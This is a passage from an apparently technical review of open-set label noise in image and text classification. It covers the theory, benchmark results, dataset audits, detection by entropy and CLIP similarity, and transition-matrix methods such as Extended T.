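The first theorem needs a further assumption, because the same noise ratios can lead to different noisy posteriors. Feng and colleagues assume that each input almost certainly belongs to one class. They regard this as typical of classification tasks, and it is reasonable for clear photographs. But this assumption and the theorem's other conditions together nearly imply its result.

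If every input almost certainly belongs to one class, its open-set ratio is close to zero or one. One input can then have clearly more open-set noise than another only if it almost certainly lies outside the known classes and the other almost certainly belongs to one of them. If the first is outside with probability 0.99, it can add at most 0.01 to the error, whatever the network predicts, because the error counts only known classes. The second must have the same total noise, about 0.99, nearly all of it closed-set. Annotators therefore mislabel it almost every time, and a network trained on those labels will almost always get it wrong.

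The theorem compares an image that hardly counts in the test with one that counts fully and is nearly always mislabelled. The result is correct, but trainers can learn little from it about the images for which they might need a theory, such as blurred or borderline ones that could belong either inside or outside the known classes.

The analysis also changes the labels of one input at a time and holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out the features that a network shares across images. Taken literally, the theory predicts that images clearly outside the class set cause almost no loss of accuracy. Any larger loss in an experiment has to come from shared features or from having fewer correct images to learn from.

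### Accuracy under easy and hard noise

Feng and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR100-O, which takes both its known and its outside classes from CIFAR-100, and on a similar dataset made from ImageNet. Using a single source avoids the difference in style between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, which also differ in content. At equal noise ratios, outside images lowered accuracy much less than flipped labels did, both for networks trained from scratch and for linear layers on frozen networks. These results support the claim better than the theorem does, since real networks share features.

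The next table gives results for plain cross-entropy on CIFAR100-O. The last two columns show how well the network recognises outside images at test time, using its highest class probability as a score. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random known image gets a higher score than a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Open-set noise | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | AUC, easy | AUC, hard |
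|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.804 | 0.770 |
| 20% | 0.804 | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.728 |
| 30% | 0.770 | 0.842 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| 40% | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.754 | 0.664 |

Between 10% and 40% noise, accuracy fell 13 points with easy noise and 4 with hard noise. The theory predicts this order for overfitted networks, but 13 points is far more than it allows for images that are mostly clear, so most of the drop must come from shared features or missing correct images. The 11.5-point gap between easy and hard noise at 40% probably comes from the labels alone, because the share of outside images is the same. Memorising "truck" for one leopard and "ship" for the next may damage a network's features more than learning to label all leopards "cat".

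Hard noise lowered the AUC by more than 10 points. Having learned that leopards are cats, the network is confident when it sees one. Easy noise lowered the AUC by only 5 points, and for the linear layers on frozen networks, more of it improved the recognition of outside inputs. A network that can't memorise the random labels has to learn to be unsure about such images, as the even target would suggest. A network that does memorise them may not learn this. Attri and Guth found that networks trained on random labels became confident on new images too, with predictions that differed from one network to the next.

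The name "easy" is therefore misleading to a trainer who cares only about accuracy on the known classes. It refers to how simple the outside images are to detect, but these images damaged accuracy the most here. A benchmark that uses only easy noise will overstate how much accuracy a repair could recover on a web dataset full of look-alikes, and understate how much the noise harms recognition of outside inputs.

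### Robust losses on the same data

Feng and colleagues also tried two robust losses, which limit the influence of implausible labels without a transition matrix. These were generalized cross-entropy (called Lq earlier) and symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term to the usual loss.

| Accuracy on CIFAR100-O | 20% easy | 40% easy | 20% hard | 40% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.804 | 0.714 | 0.847 | 0.829 |
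| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.810 | 0.708 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 0.822 | 0.729 | 0.854 | 0.814 |

The largest gain was 1.8 points and the largest drop was 2.9 points. Generalized cross-entropy also had a lower AUC than plain cross-entropy at every noise level, for both kinds of noise.

By contrast, the same loss gained 8 points on the seven-layer network with 40% CIFAR-100 images. The difference makes sense for hard noise, because the loss doesn't reduce the influence of a "cat" label on a leopard image if the network already gives "cat" a high probability. Easy noise should have been more favourable, but the gain did not appear there either. The earlier advice to try a loss that needs no matrix therefore applies best to setups where plain training does badly. Such a loss takes little effort to test, but a trainer shouldn't count on a large improvement.

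### When a correction costs more than the noise

Forward correction lowered accuracy by 3 points in Wei and colleagues' test with 40% CIFAR-100 images, where there were no flipped labels to correct. Whether that loss exceeded the harm done by the outside images depends on how accurate the network would have been without them. Where plain training already comes close to its accuracy on clean data, as in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, a 3-point loss would do more harm than the noise that the correction was meant to remove. Nobody seems to have run that exact comparison, but the risk is clear enough that those who propose using the correction should have to show that it helps.

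The need for correction therefore depends on how many labels annotators flipped between known classes, and the total share of wrong labels is a poor measure of that. A dataset with 40% wrong labels may need strong correction if the errors are mostly cats labelled as dogs, but none if they are mostly images that belong to no class, such as zoo maps. In the second case, the sensible starting point is plain cross-entropy with augmentation and some protection against memorisation.

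A classifier that will meet outside inputs after training also needs to recognize them. With 40% hard noise, plain cross-entropy still classified 83% of the known images correctly, but it was poor at telling known images from outside ones, with an AUC of 0.664. That may well be worth fixing, but loss correction is the wrong method because every target it can set is still a mixture of known classes.

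## Checking a dataset for outside examples before correcting

A trainer has to sort a random sample of examples by hand to find out how many labels annotators flipped between known classes. Automatic scores can help find individual outside examples, and comparing trained classifiers shows whether correction helps. The hand-sorting should come first, because several other problems can look like open-set noise in the other two checks.

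### Sorting a random sample by hand

The noise shares given earlier for WebVision come from an audit by Albert and colleagues of mini-WebVision, the dataset's first 50 classes. They took three random samples of about 2,000 images each and marked every image whose label was wrong. They then went through the marked images again to check whether the true class was among the 50.

| Sample | Correct | Open-set noise | Closed-set noise |
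|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,441 (72.1%) | 460 (23.0%) | 98 (4.9%) |
| Second | 1,440 (72.0%) | 429 (21.5%) | 130 (6.5%) |
| Third | 1,335 (66.8%) | 573 (28.7%) | 91 (4.6%) |
| Average | 70.3% | 24.4% | 5.3% |

For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 images, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for the open-set share and 1.0 for the closed-set share. Pooling all three samples reduces the margins to 1.1 and 0.6 points.

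The samples differ by more than this formula predicts. The open-set share is 7.2 points higher in the third sample than in the second, but the standard error of that difference is only 1.4 points. A likely explanation is that the people sorting the images judged borderline cases differently in the third sample. The real uncertainty is therefore closer to 4 points than to 1. A larger sample would not reduce it, but having two people sort the same images would show how large it is. The main finding still holds because open-set noise was three to six times as common as closed-set noise in every sample.

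T describes only images of known classes, so the relevant flip rate is 5.3 / (70.3 + 5.3), or 7%. A trainer who counted all wrong labels, including those on images from outside the class set, would assume 30%. With 50 classes and symmetric noise, backward correction would then give the recorded label a weight of 1.43 instead of 1.08.

Two audits from 2026 show how much the mix varies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked all 400,000 pages of a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, including letters, memos and invoices. Seven students did most of the work over about two years. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, whose labels people had originally checked.

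| Dataset | Open-set noise | Closed-set noise | Flip rate among known-class examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-WebVision | 24.4% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| RVL-CDIP | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet validation set | 3.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% |

Mini-WebVision has more than twice as many wrong labels as ImageNet but a slightly lower flip rate. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them very similar, so there are more ways to confuse them. Mini-WebVision would seem to need correction far more than ImageNet if we judged only by the total share of wrong labels.

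The audit form also needs an option for examples that fit several classes. Larson and Leach put 1.5% of pages in this group, and Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in a third of the ImageNet images. Without that option, a checker who prefers another fitting class may record a flip even though the original label was acceptable.

Samples can also miss errors that a full review would catch. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1% from 16,000 training pages. The full review found 9.0% on the same part of the data, and the difference is about twice the margin of error. They suggest that people who see a whole category notice more borderline pages, and that some errors show only across many documents.

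### How many examples to check

Estimating an open-set share near 24% to within 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires checking about 1,800 images. This holds only if the trainer fixes the number in advance. If the trainer keeps checking until the interval looks narrow enough or the result looks convincing, the interval will miss the true share more than 5% of the time.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops checking. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method estimated the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points after a median of 603 checks. The standard formula needed 1,481, and a stricter one that assumes nothing about the shape of the data needed 4,154. The method groups records by label and camera station, checks more records in groups whose error rates are least certain,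 and then reweights the results to avoid bias. On a text dataset of named entities, it needed 281 checks.

Their method works for any quantity to which each record adds a fixed amount, and it allows verified labels that no annotator originally used. A trainer could therefore use it to estimate the open-set share directly, by counting each record verified as "none of these" as one and every other record as zero.

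These sample sizes apply to the dataset as a whole. In mini-WebVision, a sample of 2,000 images has only 40 per class, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for the open-set share of a single class. That is too wide to identify classes with many outside images. The share can vary widely between classes. In RVL-CDIP, 15.3% of the pages labeled as letters belonged to no category, compared with 1.5% of those labeled as resumes.

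### Calculating the effect of correction from the audit

With enough checked examples, the audit also gives estimates of T and the outside row T°. The trainer can use these to work out, before training, what correction would teach the model on outside examples.

In RVL-CDIP, the most common flip is from memo to letter. Of the 25,000 pages recorded as letters, 3,253 (13%) are really memos. But the entry in T is the share of memos recorded as letters, so the trainer has to divide by the number of true memos. About 23,000 other memos are labeled correctly, so the flip rate is roughly 12%. The two figures are close only because the recorded categories are the same size. If the dataset had ten times as many memos as letters, the same 13% would mean a flip rate of just over 1%.

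The outside row comes from the recorded labels of the pages that fit no category. Of these pages, 18.5% are labeled "letter", 11.5% "handwritten" and 1.8% "resume". If the labels were spread evenly over the 16 categories, each would have 6.3%, so this is not easy open-set noise.

Under correction, the target for outside examples is t = T°T⁻¹. If T contains only the flip from memo to letter, the target for "letter" falls from 18.5% under plain cross-entropy to 18.0%, and the target for "memo" rises from 3.8% to 4.3%. Correction would therefore address a flip that affects about one memo in eight, while hardly changing what the network learns from outside pages. On these figures a c-by-c correction is defensible, although Larson and Leach did not test one. It would be much harder to defend if t had negative entries or strongly favoured a class that T° does not.

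The mini-WebVision audit is too small for this calculation because it found only 319 closed-set errors, and 50 classes allow 2,450 different flips. The audit shows that flips are rare overall, but not which ones T should contain.

### Prediction entropy after a short warm-up

An audit estimates how many outside examples there are, but finds only those in the sample. To look for the rest, a trainer can score every example by the entropy of the network's prediction:

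H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest, at log c, when it considers all c classes equally likely. The trainer measures it after a short warm-up with plain cross-entropy. Feng and colleagues used 20 epochs in their tests in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*. By then the network should have learned general patterns without memorising many individual labels, so its output should be close to the noisy posterior.

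The earlier image has probabilities of 0.3 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.5 for leopard, the outside class. For comparison, the clean case divides the leopard's 0.5 between dog and cat in proportion to their own probabilities.

| Case | Prediction after warm-up | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog 0.60, cat 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Easy open-set noise | dog 0.35, cat 0.25, eight others 0.05 each | 1.91 |
| Hard open-set noise | dog 0.30, cat 0.70 | 0.61 |

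Feng and colleagues prove that easy noise never has lower entropy than the clean case. Hard noise can have higher or lower entropy. Here it is lower, so a filter that removed uncertain images would keep the hard case and might discard the clean one. Consistent with the theory, entropy was a much better guide to easy noise than to hard noise in their experiments on ImageNet classes with 40% outside images.

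In RVL-CDIP, for example, some pages show only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. Eleven of those pages had other labels. A method that looks for disagreement between prediction and label would report the eleven as mislabelled advertisements and miss the other 43.

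Blurred or unusual images of known classes also produce high entropy, so high entropy does not prove open-set noise. A confident prediction that contradicts the label suggests closed-set noise instead. Albert and colleagues combine the two signals in a detector built into their training method.

Feng and colleagues also tried starting from two pretrained image encoders, one trained without labels and one taken from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Neither made entropy much better at detecting hard noise. This is understandable, because the classifier still learns from the recorded labels. If annotators call every leopard a cat, better features may only help the classifier learn to do the same faster.

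### Comparing the image with class names

CLIP can also score an image without any training on the noisy labels. Feng and colleagues give it the image and a set of short descriptions of the form "A photo of class y", then calculate

D = similarity to the assigned class name − highest similarity to any other candidate name.

Suppose an image of a leopard is labeled "cat", and its similarity is 0.24 to "cat" and 0.30 to "leopard". Then D is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, and this low score marks the image as suspect. In the ImageNet tests, D separated outside images from clean ones better than entropy did, for both easy and hard noise. The results are presented as histograms, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

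If the candidate list contains only known classes, a leopard may still match "cat" best and pass the test. Feng and colleagues suggest using either a list of suspected true classes or a broad set such as ImageNet's 1,000 names. The broad set would contain the right name for every outside image in their ImageNet test, but a web search can return images of things that no list includes.

Both kinds of noise can produce a low score, since a cat labeled as jasmine gets one even when cat is a known class. The trainer should also check which name matched best. A known class suggests closed-set noise, and any other name suggests open-set noise.

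CLIP also has to be accurate on the dataset's subject matter. It classified only 43.7% of RVL-CDIP pages correctly in Larson and Leach's test, so its scores would be a poor guide to outside examples in that dataset.

A language model can also check text for outside examples if its list of categories includes "out of scope". *Agentic Clustering* (2026) tested this on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. The classifier marked 891 of 1,000 outside requests as out of scope, along with 96 of 4,500 requests that belonged to a category. At those rates, about 93% of the flagged examples would actually be outside examples in a dataset where 24% are, but only 69% in one where 5% are.

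Automatic judges can also miss most errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges flagged 17% of one set of difficult ImageNet images as mislabelled, but 32% were. They found only 40% of the wrong labels. Automatic scores are therefore better for choosing which examples to inspect than for counting errors, and examples chosen this way should stay out of the random sample.

### Comparing corrected and uncorrected training

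The last check is to train with and without correction and compare accuracy on verified images, which the audit can supply. A sample of 2,000 mini-WebVision images would contain about 1,500 from known classes, which the trainer can relabel and remove from the training set. The other 500 can test how well each classifier recognises outside inputs. If the trainer also estimates T from verified images, the comparison should use different ones, or it will favour correction.

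Measuring a small difference in accuracy between two methods takes many verified images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 verified images, forward correction alone gets 60 right and plain cross-entropy alone gets 40 right. Forward correction is 2 points ahead, but the standard error is √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or 1 point. The true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 4 points, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

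Accuracy can drop for reasons other than outside examples. In *Noisy Ostracods*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested a form of forward correction on microscope photographs of ostracods, tiny crustaceans that experts had sorted into 78 genera. Hu and colleagues checked 14,320 images by hand and took the transition matrix from those checks instead of estimating it with a network. Over five runs, a pretrained 50-layer network averaged 95.8% accuracy with plain cross-entropy and 82.6% with correction.

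Hu and colleagues caution that the two scores are not directly comparable because they trained the corrected version on only 51 genera. The missing genera had about ten images or fewer each, so leaving them out is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap.

The flips may not have depended on the true class alone, and the noise certainly included more than flips between known genera. The researchers deleted 475 of the 795 faulty examples they found, mostly because a poor photograph or a broken shell hid the features needed to identify the genus. These act much like outside examples, since no label could be assigned to them reliably. The researchers also found specimens of a new genus.

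Even so, the noise seems too light to account for the result. Only 320 of the remaining 13,845 images had the wrong genus, a flip rate of 2.3%. With a matrix so close to the identity, forward correction should behave almost like plain cross-entropy, no matter what the flips depend on. Something else in the training or the code probably contributed. The test shows that correction can fail badly for reasons other than outside examples, but it does not isolate a specific cause.

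### Telling outside examples from input-dependent flips

Label flips that depend on the input break another assumption of loss correction. *Adjudicator* (2025) describes AlleNoise, a text dataset with this kind of noise, which has more than 500,000 product titles and about 15% wrong labels. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this problem from open-set noise, but the audit can, because the person checking an input-dependent flip will name a known class instead of answering "none of these".

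To test for input dependence, the trainer can divide the verified examples of one true class into groups and compare their flip rates. Suppose annotators mislabelled 5 of 100 sharp cat photographs and 25 of 100 blurred ones. The rates differ by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A single matrix would apply a 15% flip rate to both groups, which is too high for the sharp photographs and too low for the blurred ones.

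It is also useful to group examples by source. In *Noisy Ostracods*, error rates ranged from 1.2% to 8.3% across nine collection projects, although the same expert had labelled them all. Those rates include bad photographs, and the projects may have contained different genera, so they don't establish that flip rates varied within a genus. Comparing the same genus across projects would show whether they did.

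If the rates differ and there are enough verified examples, the trainer could estimate a separate c-by-c matrix for each group, but these matrices would still have no row for outside examples.

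## Adding outside classes to the transition matrix

A trainer can add the missing row directly. Let p* hold the probabilities of the c known classes followed by u, the probability that the input is an outside example, and let T* be the extended matrix, which is T with the outside row T° underneath. The noisy posterior then has its original form again:

r = T*ᵀp*

With this matrix, the flip model can account for a zoo map labeled "cat" without treating the map as a cat. But T* has c + 1 rows and only c columns, so the labels no longer determine the true class probabilities, even when the trainer knows T* exactly.

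### An outlier class from 2014

The idea of adding outside classes is older than the standard loss corrections. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014), Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues placed a matrix of flip probabilities after the network's softmax layer, which amounts to forward correction. To handle images from outside the class set, they added an "outlier" class to the network's outputs and assumed that these images receive each known label equally often.

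They pointed out that this matrix cannot distinguish a prediction that an image is certainly an outlier from a prediction that it is equally likely to show each of the c known classes, because both lead to evenly spread labels. They solved this by adding some outside images to the training set with the label "outlier". If these make up a share α of all outside images, the outside row has (1 − α)/c for each known label and α for the new one. The matrix is now (c + 1) × (c + 1) and invertible.

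Suppose there are ten known classes with no flips between them, and α is 0.05. The outside row then has 0.095 for each known label. If the network gives a zoo map probability 0.9 of being an outlier and 0.01 of being each known class, and the recorded label is "cat", the forward-correction target for the outlier class is

0.095 × 0.9 / (0.01 + 0.095 × 0.9) = 0.895.

The target almost equals the prediction, so the wrong label does little damage. At the start of training, when all 11 outputs are equal, the target is only 0.087 for the outlier class and 0.913 for "cat". The network therefore has to learn what outliers look like mainly from the images labelled "outlier", for which the target is 100% outlier.

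Backward correction would be a poor choice with this matrix. For an image labelled "outlier", the inverse gives the outlier class a weight of 20 and each known class a weight of −1.9, and a smaller α makes these weights larger in magnitude.

The method also requires the labelled outliers to resemble the unlabelled ones. In their controlled tests, Sukhbaatar and colleagues drew both from the same large collections. If a trainer labels random photographs as outliers but the dataset's real outside images are mostly leopards, the network could learn to recognise the random photographs and still classify the leopards as cats.

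In those tests, outside images did little harm even with plain training. The outlier class reduced that harm, mostly when the training set was small. It also recognised outside images better than the entropy of a plain network's prediction did. The trainer has to set α by hand, but on ImageNet a value 15% too high or too low made little difference.

The gains on real web images were small. One training set had 200,000 web images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues estimated that half were outside images. The outlier class lowered the test error from 19.2% to 18.8%, a difference of 40 of the 10,000 test images. On a mixture of web and ImageNet images with 1,000 classes, the error was 48.8% with plain training, 48.5% with the outlier class, and 48.2% with a learned matrix that had no outlier class.

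### How Extended T estimates the outside row

The main method that works without labelled outliers is Extended T, from the paper of the same name. Xia and colleagues merge everything outside the known classes into one "meta class" and estimate its row from the noisy data:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels and take its features, the values that enter the last layer.
2. Divide the images into c + 1 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres.
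3. Decide which cluster is the outside class.
4. Estimate the rows of T from anchor points, as in the standard method.
5. Copy the network's output for an image near the centre of the outside cluster into T°.

The image in the last step serves as an anchor point for the outside class. The standard method chooses anchors that have a high probability for one label, but an outside image may have no dominant label, so Xia and colleagues choose a typical member of the cluster instead. They note that the clustering doesn't have to be perfect, because T° depends only on images near the centre. A trainer can also use several of these images to reduce the effect of a cat image wrongly placed in the outside cluster.

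Flip rates can vary within a class, so the method can also divide the images into two or three larger groups and estimate a separate extended matrix for each. The versions with two and three matrices are called Extended T-2 and Extended T-3. The method then makes small adjustments to the matrices during training, as T-Revision does.

### How the weights work

Extended T weights each loss as T-Revision does, but with the outside row included. The network has an output g with c + 1 entries, and an image with recorded label y has its loss multiplied by

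g_y / (T*ᵀg)_y.

The numerator is the model's probability for class y, and the denominator is its probability for the recorded label. When annotators always label class y correctly, the weight is the probability that the recorded label is right.

The table shows the weight for an image recorded as "cat", with ten known classes and no flips between them. In the third column, outside images receive each label equally often. In the fourth, annotators label 90% of outside images "cat".

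| Model's probability for "cat" | Model's probability for "outside" | Weight, labels spread evenly | Weight, 90% labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Without the outside row, T would be the identity matrix and every weight would be 1. With that row, the label on a zoo map loses nearly all its influence once the model is confident that the map is outside the class set. The weight falls faster when outside images often get the recorded label, such as "cat", because that label is then weaker evidence of a cat.

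Giving an image a weight near zero has almost the same effect as deleting it, and deleting images does not always help. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, a network retrained without the inserted CIFAR-100 images reached 93.8% accuracy at 30% noise and 91.0% at 60%, while plain training reached 95.1% at both levels. According to the paper, this is because outside images still help the network learn features, and retraining without them leaves fewer images to learn from.

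The formula also does not specify how the network learns to use its outside output, since no training image has the label "outside". If the loss compares g with the recorded label and training treats the weights as constants, every step raises the probability of the recorded class and lowers that of the outside class. If training also accounts for how g affects the weights, the network can reduce the loss to nearly zero by assigning every image to the outside class.

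The 2020 version of the paper applies the loss to T*ᵀg, which makes the method forward correction with an extra row. That loss can raise the outside probability when a label is implausible for the known classes. But the argument that justifies the weights requires a loss on the clean prediction, g. The journal version drops the definition. Implementers should therefore monitor how much probability the outside class receives during training.

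### Why the labels no longer give one answer

With a square matrix, the hard part is finding T. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) shows that many combinations of a matrix and a set of class probabilities can explain the same noisy labels. One of them pairs the identity matrix with a model that predicts the noisy labels. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) also notes that T is not identifiable without further assumptions. But if the trainer knows T and T is invertible, the ambiguity disappears, because the inverse turns r into p.

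Knowing the extended matrix T* is not enough to recover the true class probabilities. Suppose that, for the jasmine and cat classifier, annotators never confuse the two classes but label every outside image "jasmine". Then T is the identity matrix and T° is (1, 0). If an input is recorded as jasmine 60% of the time and as cat 40% of the time, at least two explanations fit exactly: the true probabilities could be 60% jasmine and 40% cat, or 60% outside and 40% cat.

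| Explanation | Jasmine | Cat | Outside | Recorded as jasmine | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Some outside probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.4 |

The more likely known class is jasmine in the first row and cat in the second. Any outside probability between 0 and 0.6 fits equally well, and the more likely class changes at 0.2. More labels would make the estimate of the 60% more precise but would not help to choose between the rows.

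*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* shows more generally that a loss can be transferred exactly from clean to corrupted data when the corruption has a left inverse, a transformation that undoes it. T* has no left inverse because it maps c + 1 probabilities to c. The paper also shows that if two possible states of the world produce the same data but call for different decisions, no amount of data removes the risk of a wrong decision.

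The same limit applies to backward correction. To recover the clean loss for every known class, the weights on the recorded labels must come from T⁻¹. Outside images then contribute T°T⁻¹ℓ(q), which is the bias calculated earlier. No fixed weights can recover the clean loss for the known classes and also make that term zero for every prediction.

Extended T avoids this limit by letting the weights depend on the model's estimate of the outside probability. In the example, a model that predicts the probabilities in the first row gives the label "jasmine" a weight of 1, and a model that predicts those in the second row gives it a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The weighted labels then reproduce 0.6 and 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 and 0.4 in the second. Each model's weights are consistent with its own predictions, so we can't tell from the recorded labels which model is right.

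### Assumptions that restore an answer

Sukhbaatar and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding labelled outliers, which give the matrix an extra column. In the jasmine example, suppose the trainer adds enough labelled outliers that 10% of all outside images are recorded as "outlier". An input with outside probability 0.3 would then be recorded as an outlier 3% of the time and an input with outside probability zero never would, so the two explanations now predict different labels.

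One can also assume that every input almost certainly belongs to one class, known or outside. Its noisy posterior must then match one of the c + 1 rows of T*. Evenly spread labels would then indicate an outside image, because the assumption rules out images that are equally likely to show any of ten classes. This works only if T° differs from every row of T. In the jasmine example the two rows are identical, so images that annotators always label jasmine could be either jasmine or outside images. The assumption also excludes borderline images.

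A trainer could also estimate u for each image from something other than its recorded label, such as a comparison with class names in CLIP. Subtracting the outside part and applying the inverse of T would then give the known-class probabilities:

p = (T⁻¹)ᵀ(r − u(T°)ᵀ)

If u is 0.3 in the example, p is (0.3, 0.4). An error in u shifts the first entry of p by the same amount, so an estimate of 0.1 would give (0.5, 0.4) and make jasmine the more likely class.

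Extended T uses the image features to estimate T°, but its formulas include no separate measurement of u. How the network divides probability between a known class and the outside class must then depend partly on its starting point and architecture. The clusters could help, for example by giving images in the outside cluster a higher u, but the published weights do not use them this way.

### Is the smallest cluster the outside one?

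Step 3 in the 2020 version of Extended T also assumes that outside images are a minority, so it assigns the c largest clusters to the known classes and treats the smallest as the outside class. But outside images can be a minority of the whole dataset and still outnumber every single class, in which case the smallest cluster may be a known class.

Let o be the share of outside images in a ten-class dataset with equally common classes. Each known class makes up (1 − o)/10 of the data. If all outside images form one cluster, it is the smallest only when

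o < (1 − o)/10, or o < 1/11, about 9.1%.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, outside images make up 5% of the data in one of the 12 combinations of noise level and open-set share, and between 10% and 60% in the other 11. The rule therefore holds only at 5%. At 60%, the outside cluster would be 15 times as large as a known class. The method would mistake the outside cluster for a known class, and a known class, such as ships, for the outside class.

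That mistake should be visible in the estimate of T°. With 60% outside images and 20% closed-set noise, half of the remaining ships have wrong labels, so the row for ships has 0.5 for "ship" and about 0.056 for each other label. The correct outside row has 0.1 everywhere, so the absolute differences between the two rows add up to 0.8. With 10% of each kind of noise, they would add up to about 1.6. The errors that Xia and colleagues plot for T° are all below about 0.45, so this mistake probably did not occur in their experiments. Either the clusters did not match the classes as neatly as this calculation assumes, or the code used a different rule.

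The 2023 journal version by Xia and colleagues describes a different rule. It matches each cluster to the known class whose label is most common in it and treats the leftover cluster as the outside class, so the size of the outside cluster no longer matters. However, the scores with house numbers are identical to those in the 2020 version for all 12 settings, so it isn't clear which rule produced them.

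The newer rule suits outside images whose labels are spread evenly, with none dominant, but hard open-set noise is more difficult. If annotators label 60% of cats and 90% of leopards "cat", that label is the most common in both clusters. The method could then assign "cat" to the leopards and treat the real cats as the outside class. Clustering may not even separate the two, because training a network to label leopards "cat" can push their features closer to those of cats. The outside images in the CIFAR-10 tests all had labels unrelated to their content, so the results do not show how often these failures happen.

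### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent at each noise level, averaged over the three kinds of outside image and the three open-set shares. The averages are calculated from the scores Xia and colleagues report.

| Total noise | Plain cross-entropy | Forward | T-Revision | Generalized cross-entropy | Extended T | Extended T-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.4 | 88.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
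| 40% | 87.7 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| 60% | 84.2 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| 80% | 78.2 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 84.4 |

Extended T beat forward correction and T-Revision in all 36 settings. Its average lead over forward correction grew from 1.7 points at 20% noise to 5.8 points at 80%, and its lead over T-Revision grew from 0.8 to 2.5 points.

Generalized cross-entropy came much closer to Extended T. In four of the 36 settings it scored higher than the version of Extended T with one matrix, and it gave about 60% to 80% of that version's improvement over plain cross-entropy. When Xia and colleagues tested whether the differences could be due to chance, the p-values were above 0.05 in 20 of the 36 comparisons with generalized cross-entropy, 13 of those with T-Revision and two of those with forward correction. Extended T probably has a small advantage, because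 it was ahead in most of the near-ties and five runs per setting are too few to detect a small difference reliably.

T-Revision is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of the outside row, since it also weights the losses and adjusts the matrix during training. If modelling outside images produces the gain, Extended T's lead over T-Revision should grow with the number of outside images. The next table shows this lead in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of image.

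| | 10% outside images | 30% outside images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% closed-set noise | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 30% closed-set noise | 2.0 | 1.8 |

As expected, adding outside images increased the lead when closed-set noise was low. But adding closed-set noise while keeping outside images at 10% increased it at least as much, so the outside row seems to help with mislabelled cats and dogs too.

Damping could explain this. If the model can assign any image with an implausible label to the outside class, a dog recorded as "cat" also gets a lower weight. Extended T would then be partly a robust loss, which fits its small lead over generalized cross-entropy. An experiment with only closed-set noise could test this, but the journal version deliberately leaves out that setting.

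Using separate matrices for groups of images made almost no difference here. Extended T-3 beat Extended T by an average of 0.1 points, which makes sense because the closed-set flips in these tests depended only on the class. When Xia and colleagues made the flips depend on the image in the journal version, using three matrices improved results in all 18 settings, by an average of 0.5 points. Those settings used house numbers or images damaged by Gaussian noise.

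### Results on faces and clothes

Xia and colleagues also trained face-recognition networks on two collections of web photographs. VggFace-2 has 3.3 million images of about 9,100 people. MS1MV0 is noisier and has 10 million images of about 100,000 people. The table gives the average face-verification accuracy over four test sets, except in the last row, which gives classification accuracy on Clothing1M from the journal version.

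| Training data | Plain cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Forward | T-Revision | Extended T | Extended T-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VggFace-2 | 90.98 | 90.15 | 90.59 | 90.99 | 91.30 | 91.51 |
| MS1MV0 | 88.86 | 88.75 | 89.14 | 89.55 | 89.62 | 90.93 |
| Clothing1M | 68.88 | 69.45 | 69.91 | 70.97 | 71.35 | 72.59 |

Extended T-3 had the highest score in every row of the tables, but the matrix's extra row for outside classes accounts for little of its advantage. On MS1MV0, adding that row (going from T-Revision to Extended T) raised the score by 0.07 points, while going from one matrix to three raised it by 1.31. On Clothing1M, the gains were 0.38 and 1.24 points. The outside row contributed more only on VggFace-2, where both gains were about 0.3 points or less. The tables don't report variation between runs, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

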